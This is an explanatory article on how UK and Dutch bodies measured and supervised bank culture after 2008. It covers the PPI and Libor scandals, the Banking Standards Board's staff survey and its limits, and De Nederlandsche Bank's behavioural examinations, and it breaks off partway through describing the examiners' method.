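# Culture surveys and behavioural supervision in banking after the 2008 crisis

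## Why regulators began to measure culture in banks

Culture surveys and behavioural supervision are ways to examine how people inside a bank think and act, alongside older checks on its accounts and its compliance with rules. In a culture survey, staff answer questions about their own workplace. In behavioural supervision, an outside supervisor studies how people in a firm decide, lead, communicate and challenge one another. British and Dutch bodies adopted these methods after the 2008 financial crisis and the scandals that followed, because they had come to suspect that culture was one of the causes.

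Culture here means the shared values and habits that shape how people in an organisation see things and act. Misconduct is behaviour by a bank or its staff that breaks laws, rules or ethical standards. Poor financial results alone, such as losses on honest but foolish loans, are not misconduct.

Three programmes put the idea into practice. The Banking Standards Board (BSB), a voluntary membership body in the UK, surveyed the staff of its member firms every year and turned the answers into scores. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, sends examiners, including organisational psychologists, to study how boards and managers behave. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, asked firms five questions about what they were doing to find and reduce the risk of misconduct.

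### Two scandals

Banks sold payment protection insurance, or PPI, alongside loans to cover borrowers who became unemployed. Some borrowers could benefit from it, but it was expensive, and banks sold it to the mass market from the mid-1990s despite warnings from consumer groups and politicians. Until 2009 it was a mainstay of the main banks' profits and bonuses, according to an opinion piece in Left Foot Forward (2013), which put the bill for mis-selling at £15 billion and said it might more than double. Between 2011 and April 2020 firms received over 32.4 million complaints and paid out more than £38 billion, by far the largest consumer redress exercise in UK history according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020).

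Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark interest rate used to price loans and derivatives around the world. Banks supplied the estimates that determined it, and some of their staff rigged those estimates. Each household's losses were harder to see than with PPI, but the political effect was larger. In a Lords debate in December 2013, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), Lord Turnbull recalled Libor as the moment when politicians lost patience and turned to an agenda "concerned not just with structure but with behaviour, standards and culture". Parliament had set up an inquiry into professional standards and culture in July 2012, according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013), and Turnbull sat on it.

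The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found the same failure to report misconduct in two very different scandals. PPI involved branch staff, sales targets and millions of ordinary customers, while Libor involved a small number of people in wholesale markets. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission wrote that it was shocked at how many people had turned a blind eye to misbehaviour and failed to report it. It also rejected the idea that the weakness was limited to a few sub-standard banks, and considered it more pervasive.

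### Why fines and product rules looked insufficient

Banks had sold payment protection insurance (PPI) under detailed rules. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior executives followed their own interpretation of the specific rules and neglected the broader requirement to treat customers fairly. Regulators then accepted this narrow compliance as evidence of good conduct, which made the rules easy to game. Rules about one product also do not protect customers who buy a different one, and banks pushed interest rate swaps, a kind of derivative, on small businesses, many of which had no concept of what they were buying. The Commission also saw "flagrant disregard for the numerous sensible codes that already existed", so more codes of conduct would hardly have helped.

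The banks' risk, compliance and audit staff, known as the control functions, should have caught all this. They had a clear formal role but lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, recognised that its fines had been too low to stop firms from treating them as a cost of business, and the Commission called them pitiful compared with what the banks had gained. The fines also fell on the firm, while senior individuals were protected by what the Commission described as an accountability firewall. They pleaded ignorance of what went on below them or said that everyone had been party to the decision.

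Fines then grew much larger, and new cases of misconduct emerged in currency trading and retail sales. By 2017 large financial firms had paid more than $320 billion worldwide, according to *Misconduct Risk, Culture, and Supervision*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Chaly, Hennessy and colleagues, 2017). The paper cites root-cause analyses of many recent cases, in which large numbers of staff and managers often took part, encouraged the behaviour or looked away. It uses this evidence to argue against blaming the scandals on a few "bad apples" or on faulty processes at some firms. It also argues that a bank left to itself may do too little about misconduct, because a scandal at one bank damages trust in all of them and the bank that misbehaves bears only part of the harm. According to the paper, rules work only where most people are already disposed to obey them, so culture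 complements rules but doesn't replace them.

This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence about culture than it appears. Root-cause analyses start from firms where something has gone wrong, so they cannot show how often the same habits existed at firms where nothing did. There are also other explanations for why misconduct persisted. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards emphasised pay that rewarded short-term sales, an implicit taxpayer guarantee, banks too complex to manage, and weak competition. Its main remedies therefore included assigning responsibilities to named senior bankers, deferring pay for up to ten years and creating a criminal offence of reckless misconduct. It also warned that stand-alone programmes to improve culture were likely to fail if they did not address the underlying causes. In 2013, culture was thus one of several plausible causes, and nobody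 had yet shown that it could be measured well enough to warn of problems.

### From the Parliamentary Commission to the Banking Standards Board

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards created a demand for measurement, more or less in passing. Banks that wanted the public to believe they had changed would need to provide clear evidence. The Commission thought the clearest evidence would be the absence of further scandals, which is a sensible test but takes a long time. It also feared that people would mistake good intentions at the top and some early improvements for lasting change throughout an organisation. Finding out sooner whether a bank had changed would require examining it from the inside.

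The Commission also gave cautious support to a professional body for banking. Such a body might subject wrongdoers to peer pressure and shame, but an effective one could take a generation to build, and the Commission refused to treat it as a substitute for regulation. It said that the industry should fund the body, that every bank operating in the UK should belong to it, and that it should never lobby for them.

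In response, the chairs of the six largest banks and the largest building society asked Sir Richard Lambert, a former head of the Confederation of British Industry, to work out a plan in the autumn of 2013. His consultation paper of February 2014 drew nearly 200 responses (HSF Kramer, 2014), and in May he recommended an independent Banking Standards Review Council that banks could join voluntarily. Members would commit to continuously improving culture, competence and customer outcomes and would report publicly on their performance each year, according to the launch announcement in Mondo Visione's *Leading Banks Back Lambert Proposals For New Standards Body* (2014).

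The body began work in April 2015 under a slightly different name, the Banking Standards Board (BSB), and opened for membership in January 2016. Its members' fees funded it, and people from outside banking always held a majority on its board. It became the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021, when it admitted firms from the rest of the financial sector, and closed in June 2023. The history on its website lists the employee survey among its earliest initiatives. It was never a regulator. Membership was voluntary, and banks had no legal duty to act on the survey's findings.

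### The Dutch route

In the Netherlands, the crisis prompted supervisors to examine culture. They had traditionally concentrated on solvency (whether a bank's assets exceed its debts) and liquidity (whether it can pay what falls due). DNB, the Dutch central bank, concluded from the crisis that these measures reveal problems late. According to an article on VoxEU, bad behaviour in the boardroom is the root of later solvency and liquidity problems, so a bank whose accounts look healthy may already be in danger.

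The article describes an executive who dominates every decision, a board split into two camps that each pursue their own interests, and top managers who keep quiet in meetings because they feel insecure. The harm from such habits takes a long time to appear, and DNB hoped to intervene before it did. DNB also reasoned that nobody can simply enforce responsible behaviour, so the people concerned first have to notice what they are doing. It began its examinations in 2010 and carried out 52 in the first years, at 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices. According to the article, no other supervisor had treated culture and behaviour as risk factors before.

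British and Dutch regulators thus turned to culture out of concern about different risks. In Britain, PPI and Libor had drawn attention to conduct risk, the risk that a firm's behaviour harms customers or markets. DNB was concerned first with prudential risk, the risk that a bank becomes unsound or fails. Many countries divide their regulators between these two risks. In Britain the FCA regulates conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. In the Netherlands DNB is the prudential supervisor, and the Authority for the Financial Markets regulates conduct.

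The two risks overlap. Andrew Tyrie, the MP who chaired the Parliamentary Commission, said that prudential and conduct failings "have many shared causes", and Chaly and colleagues note that misconduct can reduce a bank's capital. But they are different outcomes, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Royal Bank of Scotland's prudential failure required a taxpayer rescue. PPI harmed millions of customers without itself bringing down any of the large banks that sold it. A culture measurement that forecast the first kind of event might not have forecast the second.

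### What it would take to show prediction

All three programmes raise the question of whether a poor result is a warning of later misconduct. That depends on the measurement's predictive validity, the degree to which it forecasts an outcome observed later. An entrance examination has predictive validity if the applicants who do well in it go on to do well in their studies. A culture survey without predictive validity could still record accurately what staff think, or prompt a useful conversation in the boardroom. A survey could also predict misconduct without culture being the cause, for example if harsh sales targets led to both low morale and misconduct. Four conditions have to hold before anyone can say that a culture measurement predicted misconduct.

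A culture survey can forecast misconduct only if it takes place before the misconduct does. The date of the fine or the headline is a poor guide to this, because misconduct in banking often stays hidden for years. Banks sold payment protection insurance from the 1990s, for example, but most of the redress came after 2011. A survey with dismal results in 2010 would have preceded most of the payments but followed most of the sales. A survey that detects wrongdoing already under way may be very valuable, but it is not a forecast. Interviews after a scandal are weaker evidence still, because everyone already knows the outcome.

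The outcome must also be recorded independently of the measurement. If the same employees rate their bank's culture and report in the same questionnaire how much wrongdoing they have seen, a disgruntled employee will rate the culture lower and report more wrongdoing, so the two answers will agree whether or not one predicts the other. A supervisor who judges a bank's culture to be poor may also search that bank harder and find more misconduct. Outside records help only if they were not used to assess the culture in the first place. Lambert's proposed council was to use complaint data from the Financial Ombudsman Service to assess banks' internal culture, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Standards panel will use ombudsman data to monitor bank quality*. That is a sensible use of the data, but the same complaints could not then be used to test whether the assessment was right.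 Definitions can cause the same problem. Chaly and colleagues' working definition of an unhealthy culture is one with a heightened risk of misconduct, which links the two by definition.

A third requirement is a comparison between firms with good scores and firms with bad ones. Suppose a survey gives ten banks low scores and ten banks high scores, and the regulator later fines four of the low scorers. If it also fines four of the high scorers, the scores have not distinguished the fined banks from the others. If it fines only one high scorer, the scores look more useful, but chance could still explain the result. If five of the twenty banks were fined at random, at least four would be low scorers about 15 per cent of the time. This problem persists because no country has many large banks. And if poor culture was as pervasive as the Parliamentary Commission believed, a measurement could be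 accurate for every bank and still not help to tell them apart.

Finally, the measurement must add to what the supervisor already knows about the bank. Large banks have more staff, customers and products than small ones, and so more opportunities for misconduct. If the low scorers in the example were mostly large banks, a list of banks by number of employees might have picked out the same four without a survey. So might a bank's record of earlier fines, its volume of complaints or the way it pays its sales staff. A supervisor has all this information before any culture survey begins, so the useful comparison is between banks that are similar on these measures but differ in their culture scores.

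## The Banking Standards Board's employee survey

Each year from 2016 to 2022, the BSB asked staff at its member firms to judge how far their own employer showed nine characteristics: honesty, respect, openness, accountability, competence, reliability, resilience, responsiveness and shared purpose. It expected to find these in any bank that served its customers well. It did not try to measure culture directly, because it reasoned that banks with very different cultures can treat customers equally well or equally badly, so no single culture could be the standard. By its own account, the BSB surveyed more bank staff about culture than anyone else.

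Academics from the London Business School and the London School of Economics helped develop this framework. The choice of characteristics was based on research and expert judgement, so the link between a high score and good treatment of customers was an assumption from the start. The Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2017/2018* describes this link as a hypothesis that the BSB planned to keep testing.

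### The 36 statements

Respondents rated their agreement with 36 statements about their workplace on a five-point scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The BSB later deposited its pooled results in a public archive under its final name, the Financial Services Culture Board. The UK Data Service's guide to the results, *Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) Annual Survey Data (2016-2022)*, lists every statement. They include "I feel comfortable challenging a decision made by my manager", "In my organisation I see instances where unethical behaviour is rewarded" and "I see people in my organisation turn a blind eye to inappropriate behaviour".

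Each statement counted towards one characteristic. Respect, openness, accountability and responsiveness had five statements each, honesty and resilience had four each, competence and reliability had three each, and shared purpose had two. The BSB built a separate score for speaking up, which was not one of the nine characteristics, from three statements: whether colleagues get defensive when challenged, whether the respondent would fear the consequences of raising a concern, and whether the respondent feels comfortable challenging their manager.

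Only four of the 36 statements are directly about ethical or inappropriate behaviour. The rest cover topics such as leadership, skills, customer service, feedback and stress. That breadth made the results more useful to a bank's managers, but it also let a bank improve most of its scores by treating its staff better, regardless of how it treated its customers.

The BSB asked employees in different jobs and firms how they understood the draft questions. It phrased 27 statements so that agreement was favourable and nine so that agreement was unfavourable, because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The first seven statements and the last two always appeared in the same place, and the other 27 appeared in random order. Respondents did not know which characteristic a statement belonged to.

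After the first year the BSB reworded four statements. In two of them employees had rated themselves, which most people do generously, so the new versions were about colleagues in their area. A third was about whether staff often felt under "considerable" pressure to perform. The BSB changed the adjective to "excessive", and agreement fell from 59 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2017. Changing one word thus moved the answer about as much as the survey's most improved answers moved between 2016 and 2020, so differences in wording can distort comparisons between culture surveys.

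Every bank ran the survey in the same form. Staff followed a link to the same opening page, which described the survey as external, independent and confidential. The BSB collected no names or email addresses and promised that employers would not see individual responses. Most firms invited all their staff, but a few of the larger ones invited a random sample.

### From answers to scores

Before calculating anything, the BSB deleted suspected duplicates and extreme responses. It counted a response as extreme if the person had strongly agreed with all 36 statements or strongly disagreed with all 36. Because some statements were worded positively and others negatively, someone who answered this way was very unlikely to have been reading them.

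This filter caught only the most obvious cases, so someone who clicked "somewhat agree" 36 times stayed in the data. Because three-quarters of the statements were favourable to the employer, that person's answers would average 62.5 out of 100, which is close to the real score on some statements.

The BSB then turned the answers to each statement into a score from 0 to 100. It multiplied the percentage of staff choosing each answer by a weight between 0 and 1 and added up the results. "Strongly agree" had a weight of 1 for favourable statements. The BSB reversed the weights for unfavourable statements, so a higher score was always better. The table shows the calculation for one set of answers under both kinds of phrasing.

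| Answer | Share of staff | Weight if favourable | Points | Weight if unfavourable | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat agree | 40% | 0.75 | 30 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Neither | 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Somewhat disagree | 15% | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Score** | | | **63.75** | | **36.25** |

The score for a characteristic was the plain average of its statements. Honesty, for example, was the average of four scores.

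An average of this kind does not show how opinion is divided. A bank scores 75 if every employee somewhat agrees with a favourable statement, but also if three-quarters strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree. When a small group is responsible for misconduct, as in the rigging of Libor, the dissenting answers may matter most.

The BSB then weighted the scores by headcount. Suppose a bank's support functions have 2,000 people in risk and compliance and 3,000 elsewhere. If risk and compliance scores 70 and the rest score 60, the combined score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60, or 64, however many people replied from each group. This prevented a small team with an unusually high response rate from skewing the result. The BSB made an exception for large areas with few responses, where it pooled the responses.

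Headcount weights corrected for the mix of departments but not for the mix of people within them, and some groups were consistently more positive than others. In the 2018 survey, according to the Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2018/2019*, the odds of a more favourable answer on whether senior leaders mean what they say were 2.3 times as high for staff in their first year as for those who had been at the firm for three to seven years. They were 1.6 times as high for line managers as for staff who managed nobody. Both figures allow for differences in gender, location, firm and business area. A fast-growing bank with many new recruits would therefore tend to score better than a stable one with long-serving staff, even if both behaved the same way.

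### Benchmarks and confidential reports

Each bank's board received a report comparing the bank's scores with those of other members, both for the whole firm and for business areas such as retail branches or risk and compliance. The board could see the highest and lowest scores, the median and the quartiles, but not which bank had which score. To prevent anyone from working that out, the BSB gave a comparison only if at least seven firms qualified, a minimum it lowered to five from 2020.

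To qualify, a firm also needed enough answers to meet the BSB's required margin of error, which was generally about 7 percentage points, or 9 for firms with fewer than 300 employees. A large business area needs about 200 answers to reach the 7-point margin.

Under these two rules, too few firms qualified in any year for a benchmark covering investment-bank markets staff, who include traders, or staff advising on mergers. The BSB could publish a benchmark for investment banking as a whole from 2016 to 2020, based on between five and eight firms, but not in 2021 or 2022. In 2018, 1,417 markets staff answered the survey, about 2 per cent of all respondents, compared with 11,247 staff from retail branches. The survey was therefore much better suited to comparing banks on the kind of work that had produced the mis-selling of payment protection insurance than on the kind that had produced the Libor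 scandal.

The Banking Standards Board (BSB) never published a named bank's scores, and it let each bank's board decide whether to show its report to staff or regulators. Public rankings might well have driven members away or tempted managers to coach their staff. But because the scores were confidential, outsiders could not test them against later fines or complaints. The archive does not allow this test either, because it contains each year's spread of scores without the banks' names. The BSB held the named scores, and its own comparison of them with outcomes is the closest anyone came to such a test.

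### Who took part

The table gives the yearly figures from the UK Data Service guide.

| Year | Responses | Staff invited | Response rate | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28,122 | 82,139 | 34% | 22 |
| 2017 | 36,268 | 106,092 | 34% | 25 |
| 2018 | 72,024 | 188,050 | 38% | 26 |
| 2019 | 81,664 | 194,584 | 42% | 29 |
| 2020 | 73,212 | 181,692 | 40% | 31 |
| 2021 | 45,689 | 129,661 | 35% | 24 |
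| 2022 | 41,906 | 122,281 | 34% | 23 |

These are very large numbers for a survey of workplace culture. Part of the increase in 2018 came from banks that switched from inviting a sample of employees to inviting all employees.

Even in the year with the highest response rate, 58 per cent of the people invited did not answer. The BSB's margins of error account only for chance, and they hold only if those who answered resemble those who did not. The results could be biased in either direction, because employees who have seen serious misconduct may distrust a promise of confidentiality and not reply, while those with a grievance may be especially keen to respond.

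Non-response could have caused a large error in the results. In 2019, 13 per cent of respondents said they had seen unethical behaviour rewarded. If the true figure among non-respondents was half that, the figure for all staff would be about 9 per cent, and if it was double, about 21 per cent. This would matter less for comparisons between banks if non-respondents were similar everywhere, but staff at banks where people were afraid may have had more reason to stay silent.

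Banks, too, chose whether to take part, and the group changed from year to year. The UK Data Service guide lists Barclays and Citi as participants in every year up to 2019 but not afterwards. Santander UK and NatWest Group, formerly Royal Bank of Scotland, last took part in 2020. HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide took part until the end. By 2022 the other participants were mostly small banks and building societies. They also included a car-finance lender and a currency-exchange firm, because the BSB had opened its membership to the rest of financial services.

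Each firm counted toward the pooled results in proportion to its headcount, so one large bank leaving could change them more than a dozen small ones joining. In the final year, data checks also led the BSB to remove 17,203 responses to the two statements on shared purpose, a number equal to about two-fifths of all respondents.

Self-selection also limits what the survey can show about banking in general, because it covers only banks that chose to join. These banks paid for outside scrutiny that no law required. Banks willing to do that may have had better cultures than average, or their directors may have joined because they knew they had a problem.

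### How the scores moved

Scores rose in 2017, stayed flat for two years and rose again in 2020. Most of the 2017 gains were small, but scores improved on 25 of the 33 statements that the BSB considered comparable with 2016, and fell on none. The biggest gains over the whole period were on senior leaders and how firms responded to staff, as these percentages from the BSB's reviews and annual announcements show.

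| Share of staff who agreed | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders mean what they say | 62% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong | 58% | 65% | 66% | 72% |
| The organisation responds effectively to staff feedback | 57% | 63% | 63% | 73% |

The new rules that made named senior bankers responsible for parts of their firm took effect in 2016. The BSB thought the focus on leadership helped explain the improvement in the first two rows. This is plausible, but the survey began too late to show what staff thought before the rules.

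Staff came to think better of their leaders in the same years, but their answers to questions more closely related to misconduct hardly changed. The share who said they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised a concern was 29 per cent in 2016, 27 per cent in 2017 and 28 per cent in 2019. In its announcement of the 2019 results, the Banking Standards Board (2020) reported that 14 per cent found it difficult to advance without flexing their ethical standards, and that 19 per cent saw colleagues turn a blind eye to inappropriate behaviour. It described the first of these figures, and the proportion who saw misbehaviour rewarded, as consistent since 2016.

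The BSB's published figures for one question are inconsistent. In 2019, 66 per cent of staff saw no conflict between their organisation's stated values and the way it did business. The BSB announced this as a fall of three points since 2016, but in an earlier review it had put the share at 63 or 64 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2017. By those earlier figures, the share rose between 2016 and 2017 and had lost about half of that gain by 2019.

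The years of flat scores disappointed the BSB because its members had been spending money and management time on their cultures. It suggested that the easy improvements might have come first, that recent efforts might need longer to work, or that those efforts might only have offset the strain that technology and competition put on staff. It also conceded that none of these explanations might be true. The survey could not test them because it had no comparison scores from other industries or from banks that had made no effort to improve their cultures.

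The average also hid a difference by size. Scores at the large, systemically important firms held steady in 2018 and 2019, while those at smaller firms tended to decline, on many questions from a higher starting point. By 2020 the larger firms were slightly ahead on average. Between 2016 and 2019 the scores of the middle half of firms also moved closer together on all nine characteristics. That may be good for the sector, but it makes it harder to predict from the scores which banks are riskier.

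All 36 scores rose in 2020. The Banking Standards Board (2021) noted that it had moved the fieldwork from May to September because of the pandemic, so the change covered 16 months instead of 12. Feedback, leadership and wellbeing improved most, and "supportive" and "caring" entered the five words that staff most often used to describe their employer. More than 90 per cent said their firm had treated them fairly in the crisis. The rise remained after the BSB adjusted for changes in the firms taking part. Much of it was probably due to how employers had looked after staff sent home to work, and gratitude for that is weak evidence about whether anyone was mis-selling products. The BSB had been similarly cautious about the rise in 2017, saying it could not be certain that better perceptions among staff meant better outcomes for customers.

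Averages across all staff also hid large differences between groups, so a bank relying on its overall score could miss the people best placed to warn it of problems. In 2020, 9 per cent of respondents who identified as White British said it was hard to progress without flexing their ethical standards, compared with 23 per cent of those who identified as Black or Asian. The share who felt comfortable challenging a manager was 84 per cent among White British staff, 74 per cent among Asian staff and 71 per cent among Black staff. Women answered most statements more positively than men, but they were more likely to say that colleagues turned a blind eye (21 per cent against 15 per cent in 2019).

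### Speaking up and being heard

When asked a general question about speaking up in 2017, 70 per cent of respondents said they would feel comfortable raising concerns. The BSB did not believe the figure, because experiments have shown that people greatly overestimate how readily they would speak up in a difficult situation. It paid more attention to the reasons reluctant staff gave. About 14 per cent of all respondents feared the consequences or a breach of confidence, and another 14 per cent thought nothing would be done.

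In 2018 the BSB asked staff about their experience, which was a better question. It found that 24 per cent had wanted to raise a concern in the previous 12 months. Of these, 63 per cent had done so, 25 per cent had not, and 12 per cent preferred not to say. Among those who had spoken up, 42 per cent felt that the firm had listened and taken them seriously, 40 per cent felt that it had not, and the rest were unsure. This means that about 26 of every 100 staff who had wanted to raise a concern did so and felt that they were taken seriously.

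Much depended on the subject. Staff were readiest to speak about harm to customers and most reluctant to speak about discrimination.

| Main concern, 2018 | Raised it | Felt heard, among those who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions against customers' interests | 75% | 50% |
| Ignoring internal policies | 71% | 48% |
| Actions that damage market integrity | 66% | 49% |
| Sexual harassment | 53% | 57% |
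| Bullying | 43% | 44% |
| Discrimination | 36% | 28% |

The first three rows matter most for conduct risk, and they are fairly encouraging. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of employees with one of these concerns told somebody, though only about half of those who did felt it had done any good. The row on market integrity is based on few responses, since only about 0.2 per cent of respondents, perhaps 150 people across 26 firms, named it as their main concern.

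Employees who had kept quiet could give several reasons. Sixty-two per cent feared that the firm would hold speaking up against them, and 59 per cent believed that nothing would happen. Forty-one per cent distrusted the confidentiality of the process, and the same share thought that raising the matter would make them look bad. Only 9 per cent did not know whom to tell, so a new hotline or poster campaign would have helped few of these people. Where the concern was about customers, more employees believed that nothing would happen (61 per cent) than feared the consequences for themselves (53 per cent).

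The Banking Standards Board used these answers to diagnose problems, which may have been the survey's best use. It compared 44 business areas on two measures: how many employees who had stayed silent believed that nobody would act, and how many who had spoken up felt ignored. In some areas, employees who stayed silent expected to achieve nothing, although colleagues who had spoken up were fairly content with the response. Managers in those areas needed to tell people what had changed as a result. In other areas, employees who spoke up did feel ignored, and better publicity would only have raised false hopes. A bank can act on this distinction without knowing whether its survey score predicts a fine. The BSB later tested specific remedies with its members.

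Some firms also agreed to interviews and focus groups. In 2018 nine of the 26 did so, and the BSB listened to 837 employees in 89 groups. It compared how often each theme came up in groups from the highest- and lowest-scoring business areas. In the 2017 exercise, almost all the groups from areas with low scores on accountability and speaking up described a culture of fear or blame. In one example they gave, an employee raised a concern in a forum set up for the purpose and then suffered for it in a performance review. Staff in high- and low-scoring areas alike said that their leaders talked about values, but they differed on whether the leaders lived by them.

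The discussions suggest that the scores reflected something staff could describe in their own words, and that low scores were not just the result of careless answers. The discussions are weaker evidence about causes, because the BSB picked the groups for their extreme scores, there were few groups on each theme, and the same workforce supplied both the scores and the explanations.

### Misconduct that staff had seen

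In 2017 the BSB added a question, separate from the 36 core statements, on whether staff had observed particular kinds of behaviour in the past 12 months: actions against customers' interests, actions that damage market integrity, ignoring internal policies, sexual harassment, bullying, discrimination, or anything else inappropriate or unethical. The BSB did not use any of the core statements to count misconduct.

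The BSB passed the answers to the individual firms but, for sound reasons, left the totals out of its published review. If ten people at a bank reported bullying, they might have seen ten incidents or one, and the question did not cover whether anyone had challenged the behaviour or the firm had dealt with it. More people would witness each incident in a large open-plan office than in a small branch. The public archive does contain pooled answers to the question for the industry and its business areas, but none for individual firms.

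In 2018 and 2019 the BSB instead asked employees whether they had *wanted to raise* a concern. An employee who saw a colleague mislead a customer and thought it normal would have answered no, so a bank where misconduct was routine might have produced fewer concerns than one where it was rare and shocking. In 2019 the BSB also widened the list of concerns to include workload, performance management and colleagues' competence, so a change in the total from one year to the next need not mean that behaviour had changed. It added questions on how staff had raised the concern, from speaking to a line manager to contacting an external body, and how satisfied they were with the firm's response.

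Even perfect answers to these questions could not have been an independent test of the culture scores, because both came from the same people in the same sitting.

### How the survey ended

The Financial Services Culture Board (2023), as the BSB was then called, announced on 24 January 2023 that it would close. It was solvent, but its projects took many months and it was not confident that its income would last the year. Its board concluded that the organisation was not viable in the medium term, and it closed that year.

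The announcement did not explain why income was short. Falling participation is a likely reason, since subscriptions funded the organisation and several of the largest banks had already stopped taking part in the survey. The number of staff invited had fallen from 194,584 in 2019 to 122,281 in 2022. Perhaps some banks felt they had learned what they could from five years of broadly similar results, or preferred to run their own surveys. No law obliged them to stay, and regulators did not take over the survey. The annual series ended after seven rounds, a short run given that misconduct can take a decade to come to light.

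The Lending Standards Board (LSB), another voluntary body, has since closed too. It oversaw standards that lenders had agreed to follow, including standards for business loans. Wiles (2025), in *LSB closes after 15 years of independent oversight in financial services*, reported that the largest British banks withdrew from its business standards in 2024 and 2025. Other firms then found it harder to justify taking part, as the economy was under pressure and politicians were calling for deregulation. The LSB announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, and it closed on 31 October, also solvent.

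Many of the departing banks gave as their reason the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and seems to make a voluntary code redundant. The LSB disagreed, pointing out that the Duty was not designed for lending to small and medium-sized businesses and gives customers no independent scrutiny of their bank. In its final report, it called for someone to fill the gap.

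## The Dutch central bank's examinations of behaviour and culture

DNB, the Dutch central bank, uses a method closer to a case study than to the BSB's survey, which put the same 36 statements to tens of thousands of bank staff. DNB's examiners study one group at one firm, usually the board, and try to work out why that group behaves as it does. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, DNB's 2015 handbook for supervisors in other countries, gives the fullest account of the method.

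DNB set up a department for this work in November 2010, according to the department's head, Nuijts (2018), in *DNB's bijdrage aan recente ontwikkelingen in het toezicht op gedrag & cultuur*. It added behavioural specialists to its staff, so that psychologists worked beside lawyers and people with a business management background. Sceptics inside and outside DNB asked whether a central bank was now doing consultants' work. DNB answered that its mandate was financial stability, which covered anything that might endanger that stability. By mid-2018 it had carried out about 100 examinations.

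### The iceberg model

DNB pictures culture as an iceberg with three layers, adapting an idea from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture. The top layer is behaviour, which covers anything people do that others can see or hear. Shouting counts as behaviour, but "he is angry" is an interpretation. Examiners look mainly at how people take decisions, lead and communicate. The second layer, below the waterline, is group dynamics, the patterns between people that affect how well a group works, such as trust, rivalry or pressure to agree. The deepest layer is mindset, the beliefs and values that people take for granted. For example, a taste for excitement and quick results is much more common on a trading floor than in an internal audit department.

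The lower layers matter because the same behaviour can have different causes. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of its later examinations, describes two banks that looked alike at first. At both, senior managers decided slowly, left risk and compliance staff out of key decisions and failed to act on integrity failings that DNB had identified. Both had also split into hostile subgroups. At one bank, the managers disagreed about the bank's purpose, and so about how much weight the control functions should have against the business. At the other, they disagreed about whether the bank's future required loyal leaders with a long record or newcomers. Giving the risk department more authority might have helped at the first bank, but it would not have addressed the disagreement at the second.

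Examiners can directly observe only behaviour. They infer the rest from what people do and say, so a finding about mindset involves far more judgement than a finding about who spoke at a meeting.

DNB sets minimum requirements and looks for habits it considers risky in any firm, such as groupthink. It leaves the rest to the firm and, like the BSB, has no blueprint for the right culture, although firms often ask for one.

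DNB relies mainly on research about companies in general to support its claim that behaviour can reveal trouble before it appears in the accounts. One review it cites found 55 papers on culture and performance published since 2000, most of which supported a link. DNB also cites a survey of 500,000 employees in more than 85 countries, which found that employees in cultures of high integrity were 67 per cent less likely to observe misconduct than those in cultures of low integrity. However, the same employees may have described both the culture and the misconduct. Neither the review nor the survey tested DNB's own examinations.

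### Legal powers

The legal basis for the examinations is Article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which places a general duty on banks to organise themselves in a way that keeps their operations controlled and sound. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, add that the directors who oversee management must be ready and able to challenge it. DNB concludes that a board needs the right size, expertise and information, and that its members must also behave in a way that makes challenge possible. A bank can meet the requirements for size, expertise and information even if nobody dares to contradict the chief executive, and DNB argues that it needs psychological methods to detect this.

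A bank cannot decline an examination by its supervisor, whereas it could leave the BSB. DNB tells the board which risks it has found and expects the board to deal with them, though the board chooses how. If other measures fail, DNB can replace executives. It calls this a last resort, partly because removing one person may leave the problem in place. For example, a chief executive can dominate a board only if the other members let him, and those members remain after he is replaced. Still, by 2015 DNB's examinations had led to the dismissal of board members in a number of cases.

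These powers give directors reason to be careful about what they admit. DNB also runs "fit and proper" tests to decide whether an individual may take up a senior post. The culture examiners judge groups instead of individuals, but the two teams share information when they need to. One board member described the relationship with the examiners as "charged". DNB tries to reduce this by meeting the board in person at the outset and acknowledging the tension. It reports that people often tell the examiners more than they had intended.

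### How DNB chooses a bank

DNB mostly examines firms it already has concerns about. Sometimes the concern comes from a review of risks across the sector, for example when a bank has replaced much of its senior management, and sometimes from a firm's day-to-day supervisors. DNB describes a medium-sized institution with a history of compliance problems, where neither a fine nor a stronger position for risk management had made much difference. The supervisors responsible for it asked for help because they could not grasp something about the way people behaved there. DNB has also run thematic reviews, which look at one subject, such as decision-making, at several firms at once.

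Choosing firms by risk is a sensible use of a small team, but it limits what the results can show about banking as a whole. By 2015 DNB had found serious problems with board culture at more than half of the boards it had assessed. Because DNB already had reason to worry about most of these firms, that share is a poor guide to how common such problems are across banking. Selecting firms this way also makes it hard to show that the examinations can predict trouble, because the concerns that led DNB to examine a bank might have been enough to predict it.

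### What the examiners do

The team begins by reviewing documents on the firm's business model, committees, codes of conduct, pay incentives and staff surveys. It then chooses a question to investigate. At one large institution, for instance, supervisors could not tell whether the management board, which runs the firm, or the supervisory board, which oversees it, was really in charge. The team also picks one strategic decision to examine in detail, such as a merger or a product launch. The examiners hope this will reveal habits that board members would never think to mention. They then explain their plan to the management board in person.

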